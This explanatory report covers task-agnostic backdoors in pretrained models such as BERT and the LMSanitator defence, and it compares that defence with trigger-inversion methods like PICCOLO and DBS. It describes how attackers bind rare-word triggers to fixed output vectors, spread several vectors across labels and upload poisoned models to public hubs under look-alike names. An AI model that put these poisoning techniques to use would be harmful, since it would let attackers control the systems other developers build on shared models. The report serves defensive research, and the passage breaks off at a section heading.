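# Finding and Removing Task-Agnostic Backdoors in Language Models by Inverting Attack Vectors

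## What a task-agnostic backdoor is

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into it. The model works normally until its input contains a particular signal, called the trigger, and then it gives a wrong output. In language models the trigger is usually a rare word or a short phrase. Most backdoors target a single task. For example, a backdoored spam filter lets through any email that contains the trigger. A task-agnostic backdoor is in a general-purpose pretrained model that developers download and adapt to their own tasks, and the systems they build on it inherit the backdoor. *LMSanitator* (Wei, Meng and colleagues, 2023) proposed a defence that searches for the abnormal internal output that trigger words produce, rather than for the words themselves.

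### From a sentence to a label

The research discussed here mostly concerns Google's language model BERT and its relatives, such as RoBERTa, all of which are transformers. A tokenizer first splits a sentence into tokens (whole words or pieces of words) and adds two special ones, [CLS] at the beginning and [SEP] at the end. Each token is then converted to a list of numbers, its embedding, which passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention mixes information between positions, so the numbers at each position come to depend on the rest of the sentence. The last layer produces one list of numbers per token, called the output vector. Its length, d, is 768 in BERT-base and 1,024 in BERT-large.

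The [CLS] token doesn't represent any word in the sentence, but attention lets its output vector draw on every other token, so developers treat that vector as a summary of the whole text. To classify texts, they attach to the model a small classifier that takes only this vector as input and computes a score for each label. Other tasks, such as marking which words name people or places (named entity recognition), need a label for every word, so the classifier takes each token's output vector in turn.

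During pretraining, the model learns to predict a word hidden behind [MASK] from the output vector at that position. *Exploring the Universal Vulnerability of Prompt-based Learning Paradigm* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2022) explains how the same mechanism can do classification. The developer adds "It was [MASK]." to a film review, the model predicts "good" or "bad", and a fixed list called a verbalizer maps that word to a label. So depending on the design, either the [CLS] vector or the [MASK] vector determines the label, and anyone who controls that vector controls the prediction.

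Developers adapt a pretrained model to a new task in two main ways. In fine-tuning, they continue training the model's weights together with a new classifier, which produces a full copy of the model for every task. In prompt-tuning, they freeze the weights and train only the classifier and a soft prompt, a set of numbers that takes the place of prompt words. P-tuning inserts these numbers among the word embeddings at the input, while P-tuning v2 adds them at every attention layer. According to Wei and colleagues, P-tuning trains 0.01% as many parameters per task as fine-tuning, and P-tuning v2 trains 0.1% to 3% as many.

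One frozen model can therefore serve many tasks at once, each with its own small prompt. That is the attraction of prompt-tuning and also its weak point, since a single backdoored model then reaches every system that shares it, and the weights that hold the backdoor never change. (Xu and colleagues study something with a confusingly similar name, prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the developer writes the prompt by hand and trains all the weights.)

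### Binding the trigger to a vector

In an ordinary backdoor attack, the attacker trains a classifier to give a clean text x its correct label y, but to give the same text a label y* that the attacker chooses when the trigger t is inserted. The attacker must know which labels exist, and in practice needs data from the task or a similar one. A pretrained model has no task labels because its task, such as sorting film reviews or email, hasn't been chosen yet.

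The attacker gets round this by binding the trigger to an output vector. Write f(x) for the output vector that a clean pretrained model produces for a text x, at [CLS] for instance, and f*(x) for the vector from the backdoored model. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Red Alarm for Pre-trained Models*, set out two conditions, which Wei and colleagues adopt:

- for clean text, f*(x) ≈ f(x);
- for text with the trigger t inserted, f*(x with t) ≈ v_t, where v_t is a vector the attacker fixed in advance.

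The first condition keeps the backdoor hidden, since a classifier built on the model performs about as well on normal text as one built on a clean model. The second gives the attacker control, because once the trigger is added, the classifier receives the same input, v_t, whatever x was about, and so returns the same label. *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (Shen, Ji and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which the trigger is the book title "Don Quixote". A sentence expressing love for a Harry Potter book yields a [CLS] vector with an irregular mix of values and the label "positive". The same sentence about Don Quixote yields a vector of all ones and the label "negative".

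This report uses "attack vector" to mean only v_t, the list of numbers. In computer security, the term normally means a route an attacker uses to get into a system, such as a malicious email attachment. Wei and colleagues call v_t a predefined vector (PV), and Shen and colleagues call it a predefined output representation (POR). POR is also the usual name for Shen and colleagues' attack.

One attack vector can produce different errors in different systems. As a toy example, suppose d = 4 and the attack vector is (1, 1, −1, −1). Two developers download the same backdoored model, and one builds a sentiment classifier while the other builds a spam filter. Each classifier multiplies its four weights by the corresponding entries of the model's output vector, adds the products, and picks one label if the sum is above zero and the other if it is below.

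| | Sentiment classifier | Spam filter |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | (0.5, −1, 1, 0) | (−1, 0, 0.5, 1) |
| Label if the sum is above zero | positive | spam |
| Label if the sum is below zero | negative | not spam |
| Output vector for a clean text | (0.8, −0.6, 0.9, 0.2) | (−0.7, 0.3, 0.4, 0.9) |
| Sum and label | 1.9, positive (correct) | 1.8, spam (correct) |
| Output vector with the trigger added | (1, 1, −1, −1) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
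| Sum and label | −1.5, negative (wrong) | −2.5, not spam (wrong) |

The attacker did not choose the labels "negative" and "not spam", which resulted from weights that the two developers trained later on data the attacker never had. Zhang and colleagues found that the same trigger could lead to different labels even when they fine-tuned the same backdoored BERT on the same data, if they used different random seeds, which change the classifier's starting weights, among other things.

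### Why attackers plant several vectors

In the toy case, the trigger does not change the label of a review that is already negative. To turn negative reviews positive, an attacker needs a second trigger whose vector is on the other side of the classifier's boundary, and has to choose that vector before the boundary exists.

A linear classifier computes its scores as W·v + b, where W holds the weights and b is a constant for each label. For two labels, Shen and colleagues reason that replacing v with −v gives −W·v + b, the closest the attacker can come to reversing the scores without changing W or b. In the table above, the vector (−1, −1, 1, 1) would give sums of 1.5 and 2.5, hence "positive" and "spam". With more labels the attacker needs more directions, and orthogonal vectors are a natural choice. Two vectors are orthogonal when their entrywise products add up to zero, which means that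 neither points even partly along the other. Any classifier would give two nearly parallel vectors nearly the same scores, so one of the two triggers would be wasted. Orthogonal vectors give the attacker separate chances of hitting different labels, and a space with hundreds of dimensions has plenty of room for them.

Wei and colleagues write that attackers usually plant multiple orthogonal vectors. The attack papers are less strict. Xu and colleagues come closest to full orthogonality. They take the six ways of arranging two 1s and two −1s in four places and repeat each pattern 256 times to fill 1,024 dimensions. Each vector is then opposite to one of the others and orthogonal to the remaining four. Zhang and colleagues require only that the vectors be far apart.

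Shen and colleagues compare two schemes. The first uses nine vectors that change in steps from all −1 to all 1, with neighbours agreeing in seven-eighths of their entries. The second divides the vector into three equal blocks and fills each block with either 1s or −1s, giving eight vectors. No two of these are orthogonal, because three equal blocks don't allow two vectors to differ in exactly half their entries, but any two differ in at least a third.

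The second scheme did better. Shen and colleagues injected the backdoors and fine-tuned the models ten times, and counted how many of a task's labels at least one trigger could reach. On AG News, a set of news stories with four topics, the stepwise scheme reached 75% of the labels on average and the block scheme 95%. On a YouTube dataset with nine labels, the figures were 45.6% and 67.8%, and roughly doubling the number of triggers raised them to 58% and 82%. Good spread seems to be what matters, and orthogonality is one way to get it. The attack is still limited, because an attacker who wants a particular label out of nine may find that no planted trigger leads to it. An attacker who only wants errors needs just one trigger that leads away from the true label.

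Once a system is running, the attacker has to find out which label each trigger produces. *Expose Backdoors on the Way* (2022), a paper on detecting triggered inputs, describes this as a search through the planted triggers for one that makes the model always predict the target label. Zhang and colleagues submit each trigger alone and record the prediction. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *UOR*, found this unreliable because a trigger alone sometimes lands in a different region from a trigger inside a text. They instead insert the trigger into ordinary texts and take the most frequent prediction.

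### Five attacks

Three attacks use fixed, hand-chosen vectors. They differ in which token's output they manipulate and in how they keep the model behaving normally on clean text.

POR, the attack of Shen and colleagues, targets [CLS] for text classification, and can target all tokens for tasks that label each word. To preserve normal behaviour, it trains the attacked model to match the outputs of a frozen clean copy on clean text. NeuBA (for "neuron-level backdoor attack"), from Zhang and colleagues, also forces outputs such as that of [CLS] to a fixed vector, but instead of using a reference copy, it continues pretraining the model to predict hidden words in clean text while the model learns the backdoor. BToP, from Xu and colleagues, also keeps that pretraining task, but targets [MASK] because the systems it is meant for take their label from that token.

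All three papers report high attack success rates (ASR), the share of triggered inputs that the model misclassifies, but they count successes differently. Xu and colleagues report an average of 99.5% for BToP on six datasets with RoBERTa-large, counting an attack as successful if any one of the six triggers changes the prediction. For NeuBA on SST-2, a set of film-review sentences, Zhang and colleagues report 100% toward "positive" and 93% toward "negative" with BERT, taking the best result for each label across seeds. Accuracy on clean text was 93.2%, compared with 93.6% for an unmodified model.

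Shen and colleagues tested the NeuBA model that its creators had released, placing one trigger at the start of each text, and found an average of 31.0% over the six triggers, with a range from 6.5% to 98.7%. Their own POR triggers averaged 78.3% in the same comparison. Their results call for some caution because they were testing a rival method, but the two sets of numbers are compatible. The higher figures are a fair measure of the danger, since an attacker can try all the triggers and keep the best one, but they are a poor guide to how a typical planted trigger behaves.

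Text length also matters, because a single trigger word in a long text may not move the output vector far enough. Using rare words such as "solipsism" and "serendipity" as triggers, Shen and colleagues needed an average of 2.4 insertions to flip the label of an Amazon review and 1.9 to flip the label of a tweet.

The other two attacks don't use a hand-chosen vector. BadPre (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2021) corrupts the word-prediction task itself. When the trigger is present, training rewards the model for predicting a random wrong word instead of the hidden one. The trigger then makes the model's outputs go wrong without pushing them toward a particular vector. Chen and colleagues class the attack as untargeted because it aims for any incorrect answer rather than a specific one. Although BadPre does not aim at [CLS], *Obliviate* (Kim, Song and colleagues, 2024), a paper on defending models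 whose weights stay frozen, reports that it still does considerable damage to classifiers.

UOR, the attack of Du and colleagues, does give each trigger a characteristic output, but the vectors are learned in training instead of picked by the attacker. Du and colleagues argue that hand-picked vectors may cover the output space unevenly and miss some labels, and that vectors suited to one model may not suit another. Their training method, a form of contrastive learning, pulls together the outputs of all texts that share a trigger and pushes apart the groups that belong to different triggers, which spreads the groups over the space. A separate penalty keeps the outputs for clean text close to those of a clean model. POR, NeuBA and BToP have attack vectors in the strict sense, fixed in advance. UOR has something similar after training, and BadPre has no prescribed vector. This difference matters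 for a defence that searches for such vectors.

In this literature, "task-agnostic" can also describe a backdoor detector. Lyu (2025), in *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models*, presents TABDet (Task-Agnostic Backdoor Detector), a tool for checking finished models. It inserts many candidate trigger words into texts, records the scores that the model's final layer gives to the correct labels, condenses those scores into a summary of standard form, and passes the summary to a small neural network that classifies the model as clean or backdoored. TABDet is called task-agnostic because the same detector works on models built for different tasks, but the backdoors it looks for need not be task-agnostic. Since TABDet works from label scores, it needs a model that already has a classifier, which a freshly downloaded pretrained model lacks.

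### How the backdoor reaches its victims

All five attacks assume the same supply chain. Training a large language model from scratch costs more than most developers can afford, so they download one from a public hub such as Hugging Face, where anyone can upload a model. When Wei and colleagues wrote, the hub held more than 60,000 models, far too many for its maintainers to review individually. The attacker uploads a backdoored model, a developer adapts it with clean data and deploys it, and the attacker then sends it text that contains a trigger. In Wei and colleagues' conference slides, the trigger is the two letters "cf", which make the model classify a favourable film review as negative when they are inserted mid-sentence. A spammer can insert a trigger even more easily, because the spammer writes the text that the filter classifies.

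The attacker has to get people to choose the backdoored model. Du and colleagues suggest advertising it as the newest model for some language or specialist field, or uploading it under a near-copy of a trusted name, such as "fasebook/bart" for "facebook/bart". Making the model takes little time because the attacker can start from an existing open model. Wei and colleagues backdoored RoBERTa-base in less than 25 minutes and RoBERTa-large in less than 70 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Shen and colleagues published a backdoored model on Hugging Face and reported it, and the company confirmed that the threat was real. This shows that such a model can get onto a hub, but not that criminals have put one there. Xu and colleagues concede that the attack's reach is limited to people who happen to download the wrong model.

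The attacker knows everything about the pretrained model, including its structure, its weights, the triggers and the vectors they produce. The attacker does not know the task, the developer's data, the design of the classifier or the soft prompt. After the upload, the attacker can only send queries to the finished system and look at the answers.

The defender, usually the developer, has the model's weights, chooses how to adapt it and can inspect every output vector, but does not know whether there is a backdoor, how many triggers it has, what they are or which vectors they lead to. Accuracy tests do not help, because the attacker has trained the model to pass them. If the attacker has presented the model as a new one for a specialist field, there may also be no clean original to compare it with. Wei and colleagues assume only that the defender has the model and some ordinary clean sentences,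 which anyone can collect from the internet. Their experiments use 2,000.

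## Why searching for the trigger stalls on these backdoors

The most direct way to expose a backdoor is to recover its trigger. Trigger inversion tries this by searching for an input that makes the suspect model misbehave. It has worked well on ordinary backdoors, first in image classifiers and later in text classifiers. But when Wei and colleagues ran a leading inversion method for text on task-agnostic backdoors, it found none of the planted triggers.

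### From images to words

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced trigger inversion as a defence for image classifiers. In an example from Wang's conference slides, a backdoored classifier labels stop, yield and do-not-enter signs correctly until the trigger appears on them, then labels them all as speed-limit signs. The defender knows neither the trigger nor the attacker's chosen label, so for each label they search for the smallest change that makes the classifier assign it to every image. If a small change is enough for one label, that label is probably the attacker's target, and the change approximates the trigger.

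For each label y, the search looks for the change t that minimises

L(t, y) = the average, over clean inputs x, of −log P(y | x with t),

where P is the probability that the complete classifier gives to y. This quantity, the loss, is close to zero when t sends every input to y. The search doesn't try out triggers one at a time. It computes the gradient, which describes how the loss would change if each number in t rose slightly, then adjusts all the numbers in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats. This suits images because a pixel can become slightly brighter. (Even in images the approach has gaps. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that it assumes a fixed pattern and misses triggers such as a change of artistic style.)

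BERT turns each token into an embedding by looking up a row in a table of about 30,000 rows. No gradient passes through this lookup, and a word can't be changed in small steps. A search can instead adjust the 768 numbers of an embedding directly, but the table's rows fill only a tiny part of the space of possible embeddings, so the search usually ends at an embedding that matches no word. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a model whose real trigger was "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word, "lankan", changed only a quarter of them.

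The trigger's length also complicates the search. An image search can start with a large patch and shrink it gradually, but a phrase can only shrink by whole words. Starting with a long phrase doesn't help, because in sentiment analysis it is easy to find a string of words that makes even a clean model give every sentence the same label. Such a string is an adversarial example, an input that fools a model without relying on a backdoor.

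### Three searches over words

In *T-Miner*, Azizi, Tahmid and colleagues (2021) train a second model, a generator, instead of optimising words. The generator learns to change random sequences of words as little as possible while making the suspect classifier give the wrong label. They then test each of the few hundred words the generator adds most often, and judge the classifier to be backdoored if any of them has a high ASR. The method needs only the classifier, not clean text, and they report 98.75% accuracy on 1,100 models.

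In a backdoored classifier, the trigger should be the easiest change for T-Miner's generator to learn, but Liu and colleagues found that this often fails in large transformers. On several sets of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT models, about half of them backdoored, T-Miner was 43% to 59% accurate, roughly the same as guessing. Its accuracy was 88% on a set of smaller recurrent networks of the kind it was built for. For the "immensity" model, the generator added words such as "minority", "concord" and "robbers", none of which had an ASR above 0.3.

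PICCOLO, Liu and colleagues' own method, makes the lookup differentiable, meaning that gradients can pass through it. The steps are:

1. Represent each word as a list of 7,000 probabilities, one for each word in a dictionary of common words. A known word has probability 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere.
2. Multiply this list by one table that converts words to tokens and another that converts tokens to embeddings. For known words the result is the same as an ordinary lookup, so the model behaves as before.
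3. Insert unknown words into clean sentences and adjust their probabilities until the classifier gives the label under test. Repeat for every label.
4. Take the most probable words and try them alone and in pairs. If any has an ASR above 0.9, judge the model to be backdoored.
5. Otherwise, apply a word-discrimination test to each likely word.

Working with whole words matters because a rare word usually consists of several tokens. BERT, for example, splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". A rival method that optimised the three tokens separately produced "im", "van" and "duty", which don't form a word and had an ASR of only 0.7. PICCOLO instead adjusts all the tokens of a word together.

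The word-discrimination test is for long triggers, where the search may recover only a word or two. For each candidate word, Liu and colleagues first train a simple linear classifier to tell from the [CLS] vector whether the word is in the sentence. Its weights show which entries of the vector encode the word. They then measure how strongly each entry affects the suspect classifier's score for the target label. If the two lists match closely, the suspect classifier is unusually sensitive to that word. They multiply the lists entry by entry, add the products, and flag the model if the sum exceeds 170. In one model with a seven-word trigger, no single trigger word or pair of them changed the label, but "belief" scored 193. In a clean model, the most likely candidate scored 119.

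Liu and colleagues tested PICCOLO on 3,839 models and reported about 90% accuracy in most settings. Many of the models came from TrojAI, a backdoor-detection competition run by the US intelligence research agency IARPA, in which PICCOLO came first in two of the three rounds on text.

DBS, from Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, also searches over a weighted mixture, this time of all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. (The first author is not the Shen behind the POR attack.) Its problem is that a mixture can reach a very low loss without being close to any single token. DBS controls this with a number called the temperature, λ. If w_j is the raw weight of token j, its share of the mixture is

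α_j = exp(w_j / λ) / Σ_k exp(w_k / λ).

This formula, the softmax, makes the shares add up to 1. Lowering λ exaggerates the differences between them. With only three tokens and raw weights of 2, 1 and 0, the shares are:

| Temperature λ | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| 0.1 | more than 0.99 | less than 0.01 | less than 0.01 |

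At a low temperature the result is practically a real token, which is what the defender wants. But a search that starts there tends to get stuck at tokens that don't work, because the loss surface (the loss across all possible settings) is rugged, with shallow low points that can trap the search. DBS therefore starts at a high temperature, where the surface is smooth and the loss is low in a wide area around the true trigger. Once the loss is small, DBS lowers the temperature, which narrows this area while keeping the trigger inside it. If the loss stays high after a reduction, DBS perturbs the search at random, and if that fails, it returns to a higher temperature.

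The rollback depends on recognising a wrong answer. In most optimisation problems, a low point may not be the lowest, but Shen, Liu and colleagues argue that a search for a backdoor trigger can be checked by its loss. They reason that because the attacker trained the model to give the target label whenever the trigger is present, the true trigger must have a very small loss, and any result with a larger one is wrong. They report that DBS beat four other methods, including T-Miner, on about 1,700 models.

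### What changes when the backdoor has no label

All three methods need a classifier, which a downloaded pretrained model doesn't have. For poisoned pretrained models, Shen, Liu and colleagues recommend that the defender train a classifier on top and then run DBS. A planted trigger still tends to send different texts to the same label in this classifier, so the search still makes sense without a target label. But the lack of a target label removes several things the search relies on.

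Most importantly, the true trigger is not guaranteed to have a small loss. Here the developer trains the classifier on clean text, so it is never trained to be confident about the attack vector. The toy sentiment classifier from the previous section gave the attack vector a sum of −1.5, which the usual conversion turns into a probability of 0.82 for "negative", a loss of 0.20. That is enough to change the label, but a few strongly negative words might well have a lower loss. A search that only looks for a low loss would then prefer those words to the trigger, and DBS's rule for recognising wrong answers could reject the trigger.

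PICCOLO's word-discrimination test has a similar weakness. It checks whether a classifier has learned to rely on a particular word. Nothing in clean training data would teach a classifier to do this, since the link between the trigger and the output is in the pretrained model.

Planting several triggers also makes it harder to find a target label by comparing labels. Inversion methods rely on the target label being much easier to reach than the others, but an attacker who spreads six vectors widely may have a trigger for almost every label. This matters less for DBS, which flags a model if the lowest loss for any label falls below a threshold, even if no label stands out.

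Wei and colleagues attribute the stalling mostly to the shape of the loss surface. They plotted PICCOLO's loss around the correct trigger for two backdoored models, one with an ordinary backdoor and one with POR. A wide basin around the trigger lets a search reach it from many starting points. The loss slopes gently around the ordinary backdoor's trigger, but POR's trigger sits in a small, steep basin surrounded by peaks. A search that starts outside those peaks gets no useful signal about which way to go. A third plot shows a wider basin for LMSanitator, which looks for an abnormal output vector instead of a change of label.

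The plots fit the poor results, but they are limited evidence. Each shows a two-dimensional slice of a surface with thousands of dimensions, for one attack, and gives little indication of how often a search starts near the basin. Wei and colleagues also suggest that PICCOLO's extra word-encoding steps make the model deeper and so harder to optimise. That can't be the whole explanation, since PICCOLO uses the same steps on ordinary backdoors and does well. LMSanitator's surface isn't easy to search either. Wei and colleagues describe it as flat in most places, and before they added measures to help the search, only about one run in 20 succeeded on RoBERTa-large with a single planted vector.

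### The direct comparison

To compare the methods, Wei and colleagues planted six POR backdoors in each of 12 transformer models. For PICCOLO, they trained a classifier on each model using AG News and ran the search five times for each of the four labels, or 20 times per model. They also ran LMSanitator 20 times per model, without a classifier. The table shows how many runs converged (settled on a solution) and how many of the six planted attack vectors LMSanitator found. PICCOLO found no true trigger in any model.

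| Model | PICCOLO: runs converged | LMSanitator: runs converged | LMSanitator: true vectors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-large | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| BERT-large | 0 | 15 | 4 |
| BERT-base | 0 | 7 | 4 |
| DeBERTa-large | 0 | 11 | 6 |
| DeBERTa-base | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ALBERT-large | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| ALBERT-base | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ERNIE-2.0-large | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| ERNIE-2.0-base | 0 | 4 | 2 |
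| XLNet-large | 2 | 20 | 2 |
| XLNet-base | 1 | 20 | 2 |
| Total | 8 of 240 | 93 of 240 | 33 of 72 |

PICCOLO converged on five of the 12 models, and according to Wei and colleagues, it found adversarial examples each time. LMSanitator found at least one true vector in every model but fewer than half of the planted vectors overall. It found all six only in DeBERTa-large. On both XLNet models, all 20 runs converged but found only two of the six vectors. Running time doesn't explain the difference between the two methods, since PICCOLO took just under six minutes to scan a BERT-base model and LMSanitator took about seven.

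The comparison is not entirely fair to PICCOLO. Wei and colleagues removed its word-discrimination test because, they argued, it only works when the backdoor is in the classifier. The reasoning is sound, but they didn't check it by experiment, and on ordinary backdoors, removing the test cut accuracy from 91% to 77% in Liu and colleagues' experiments. Still, the test only runs after the search has produced candidate words, so its absence can't explain why 232 of the 240 searches never converged.

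A more serious concern is that PICCOLO can only return words in its dictionary, which by default contains 7,000 common words. Wei and colleagues' usual triggers are letter pairs such as "cf", "mn" and "tq", which are unlikely to be included. In describing this test, they don't name the triggers or say whether they enlarged the dictionary. If they used their usual triggers and the standard dictionary, PICCOLO probably couldn't have recovered a true trigger. Liu and colleagues had already measured this weakness on ordinary backdoors. When they chose triggers from outside the dictionary, PICCOLO detected only 53% to 58% of the backdoored models. Using a dictionary that included the triggers raised this to between 83% and 87%.

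PICCOLO also had to find the exact trigger word, while LMSanitator only had to reproduce the trigger's effect on the output. A defender deciding whether to trust a model doesn't need the exact word, so a fairer measure would be how often each method distinguishes backdoored models from clean ones. This test couldn't measure that because all 12 models had backdoors. Some of PICCOLO's 20 runs may also have had no chance of success, if they targeted a label that no planted trigger produced.

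Wei and colleagues say that DBS struggles to converge on task-agnostic backdoors, but they did not include it in the comparison and give no figures for it. They argue that DBS differs from PICCOLO only in how it filters out wrong answers, and that filtering doesn't help if the search never reaches the right one. This understates the effect of DBS's falling temperature, which changes the surface being searched and widens the area around the trigger at the start. It was meant to overcome obstacles like a small, steep basin. DBS might still fail, particularly if the true trigger's loss is too high to pass its checks, but only an experiment could settle that.

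The test does show that PICCOLO's search for a change of label, run in this way, rarely makes progress on POR backdoors. The difficulty comes from the search's goal as well as from searching over words, and a search over words could have a different goal. Patronus, a later defence, also searches for trigger words in pretrained models, and its search does converge.

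## How LMSanitator recovers the attack vectors

LMSanitator looks for an input that makes the pretrained model's output vector behave as it would if a trigger were present, whereas PICCOLO and DBS look for a word that makes a classifier give every text the same label. In their conference slides, Wei and colleagues use the same diagram for both designs, changing only one box from "Target Label" to "Exceptional Output".

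The new goal has two practical benefits. The search doesn't need a classifier, so a developer can run it on a model right after downloading it. The search also doesn't have to produce a real word, because the developer needs the output vector rather than the trigger. It can therefore adjust embeddings directly, without PICCOLO's word-encoding steps.

LMSanitator adjusts the input until the output looks abnormal, then records that output. The term "vector inversion" can suggest that the search instead starts from an output vector and works backwards. The search needs a definition of "abnormal" that doesn't depend on knowing the attack vector.

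### Two signs of a trigger

Wei and colleagues base their definition on two observations, which they illustrate with a BERT-base model that they backdoored with POR.

**A trigger moves the output vector much further than other words do.** They took one film-review sentence from SST-2, inserted either a trigger or one of 200 random other words, and recorded the [CLS] vector each time. In a plot of the results, the vectors for ordinary words lie close together and those for the triggers lie far away. Write D(a, b) for the distance between the output vectors for texts a and b. For a sentence x, a trigger t and any two ordinary words w₁ and w₂,

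D(x with w₁, x with t) ≫ D(x with w₁, x with w₂).

**Different sentences with the same trigger have nearly the same output vector.** They took 200 sentences, made a second copy of each with a trigger inserted, and plotted all 400 vectors. The original sentences are scattered across the plot, while the triggered copies gather at one point. For two clean sentences x₁ and x₂,

D(x₁ with t, x₂ with t) ≪ D(x₁, x₂).

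The gathering follows almost directly from the attack's training goal, since v_t is the same for every x. The large movement also requires v_t to be unlike the vectors the model produces for normal text. A hand-chosen pattern of 1s and −1s easily meets this condition, but the definition of a task-agnostic backdoor doesn't guarantee it. An attacker can also train the model to avoid either the gathering or the large movement, though this weakens the attack somewhat.

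Wei and colleagues also measured these distances on more models and six text-classification datasets. They used only one attack, POR, for all of these measurements. NeuBA and BToP also tie triggers to fixed vectors, so it is reasonable to expect the same pattern from them.

### The search's starting point

The search uses two identical copies of the suspect model, both with frozen weights. The auxiliary copy receives a clean sentence. The target copy receives the same sentence with a soft prompt of seven embeddings inserted at a random position. The search changes only the prompt, which in BERT-base consists of 7 × 768 = 5,376 numbers.

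The reference point is the auxiliary copy's output for that sentence without the prompt. Because the auxiliary copy is made from the suspect model, the defender doesn't need a clean original. The POR attack also compares a model with a frozen copy, but it does so to keep their outputs similar, whereas LMSanitator increases the difference between them.

Wei and colleagues chose seven embeddings because most words are one to three tokens long, so the prompt has room for a trigger of up to three words. They also cite earlier research showing that a small part of a long trigger phrase is often enough to activate a backdoor. The random position suits attackers' triggers, which have to work wherever they appear in a text.

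The clean text is 2,000 sentences from WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The attacker had used none of these sentences to plant the backdoor. The search processes them in batches of 32. The defender must also choose which output vector to examine. Different attacks target different vectors, so in their detection tests Wei and colleagues ran separate searches on the vectors for [CLS], for [MASK] and for ordinary tokens.

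### Measuring distance

The search turns each sign of a trigger into a loss and adjusts the prompt to lower the total. Write F_tar for the output vector of the target copy, which has the prompt, and F_aux for that of the auxiliary copy. The distance loss is

L_D = −(the average, over clean sentences, of MSE(F_tar, F_aux)).

MSE, the mean squared error, is the average of the squared differences between matching entries of two vectors. The search minimises the loss, so the minus sign in L_D makes the search push the two vectors apart.

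In the toy sentiment classifier from the first section, the trigger changed the clean text's output vector from (0.8, −0.6, 0.9, 0.2) to (1, 1, −1, −1). The differences are 0.2, 1.6, 1.9 and 1.2, and their squares average 1.91, so L_D is −1.91. If an ordinary word changed the vector to (0.7, −0.5, 0.9, 0.3), L_D would be only −0.0075.

By default, Wei and colleagues count a run as having found something when L_D falls below −0.1, which is a loose threshold. Suppose an attack vector consists of 1s and −1s whose signs are unrelated to those of the clean output. The mean squared error between the two is then about 1 plus the average square of the clean entries, at least ten times the 0.1 required. The loose threshold allows for outputs that don't quite reach the attack vector, but it also admits many prompts unrelated to a backdoor. Wei and colleagues used a stricter threshold for some models,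 requiring L_D to fall below −0.5 when testing whether a RoBERTa-base model was backdoored.

### Measuring agreement between sentences

The diversity loss measures how closely the output vectors for different sentences agree. Its formula is

L_div = −(the average, over the d entries of the output vector, of the entropy of that entry across the batch).

Entropy measures how evenly a total is divided into shares. If the shares p₁, p₂ and so on add up to 1, the entropy is −Σ p_i ln p_i. It is highest when all the shares are equal, and for B equal shares it is ln B. Here, high entropy means that an entry has similar values across the sentences in the batch. If the values are identical, the shares are equal and the entropy is at its maximum.

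Output vectors contain negative numbers, so computing their entropy requires converting the entries to shares first. Wei and colleagues don't specify the conversion. The examples here assume a softmax, the usual way to turn positive and negative numbers into shares. This is the formula DBS uses for its token mixture, here with the temperature set to 1.

If one entry of the output vector is 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 for the three sentences in a batch, the softmax gives shares of 0.301, 0.332 and 0.367. Their entropy is 1.095, just below the maximum of ln 3 = 1.099. If the values are −1.2, 0.3 and 1.5, the shares are 0.049, 0.220 and 0.731, and the entropy falls to 0.710.

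Wei and colleagues stack the batch's output vectors into a table and transpose it, so that each row holds one entry's values for all the sentences. Without transposing the table, the formula would compare the entries within a single vector, and the search would favour vectors whose entries were all alike. An attack vector that is half 1s and half −1s would then score badly even if every triggered sentence produced it exactly.

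The next table shows the same entry in four invented cases. The distance column compares each case with the values without a prompt, and the last column adds the two losses with equal weight, as Wei and colleagues do.

| | Values for three sentences | Mean squared distance | Entropy | L_D + L_div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | −1.2, 0.3, 1.5 | 0 | 0.710 | −0.71 |
| Harmless prompt | −1.1, 0.3, 1.4 | 0.007 | 0.751 | −0.76 |
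| Prompt that acts like a trigger | 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 | 1.69 | 1.095 | −2.78 |
| Prompt that scrambles the output | 0.8, −1.1, −0.4 | 3.19 | 0.817 | −4.01 |

The combined loss easily separates the trigger-like prompt from the harmless one, but it is even lower for the scrambling prompt, whose outputs don't agree with each other. The entropy can't exceed ln B, so the diversity loss has a lower limit, while the distance loss has none. A prompt that moves the outputs far enough can therefore have a low combined loss however much they disagree, so LMSanitator has to check agreement separately after the search.

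### How close the outputs must be

That check is a threshold on the diversity loss. Wei and colleagues set it at −3.446 for batches of 32, so a candidate passes only if its average entropy is at least 3.446. This is within 0.02 of the maximum, ln 32 ≈ 3.466, which corresponds to perfect agreement among the outputs.

The two numbers are close, which supports the reading above that the entropy is taken across the 32 sentences, uses natural logarithms, and is averaged over the vector's entries rather than summed. This can't confirm the softmax, because any way of forming 32 shares has the same maximum entropy.

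If the conversion is a softmax, the threshold also says how much the outputs may vary. When an entry's values differ only slightly across a batch, their entropy is approximately

ln B − s²/2,

where s is the standard deviation of the values, a measure of their typical distance from the average. For 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, s² is 0.0067, and the formula gives 1.095, the same as the full calculation. Setting ln 32 − s²/2 equal to 3.446 gives s ≈ 0.20. An entry that the attacker set to 1 could thus range from about 0.8 to 1.2 in most sentences. This is a fairly strict test of agreement compared with the loose one for distance.

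This is also why the threshold depends on batch size. For a batch of 64, the maximum is ln 64 = 4.159, and the equivalent threshold would be about −4.139. Wei and colleagues tell users to lower the threshold for larger batches but give no formula. They also adjusted it slightly for some models. For RoBERTa-base they used −3.449 in the detection tests, which reduces the permitted spread to about 0.18. For XLNet-large they used −3.440 when searching for as many vectors as possible, which raises the spread to about 0.23. Changes in the third decimal place therefore make a noticeable difference, and a defender who sets the threshold slightly wrong may reject real attack vectors or accept false ones.

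### Restarts and step size

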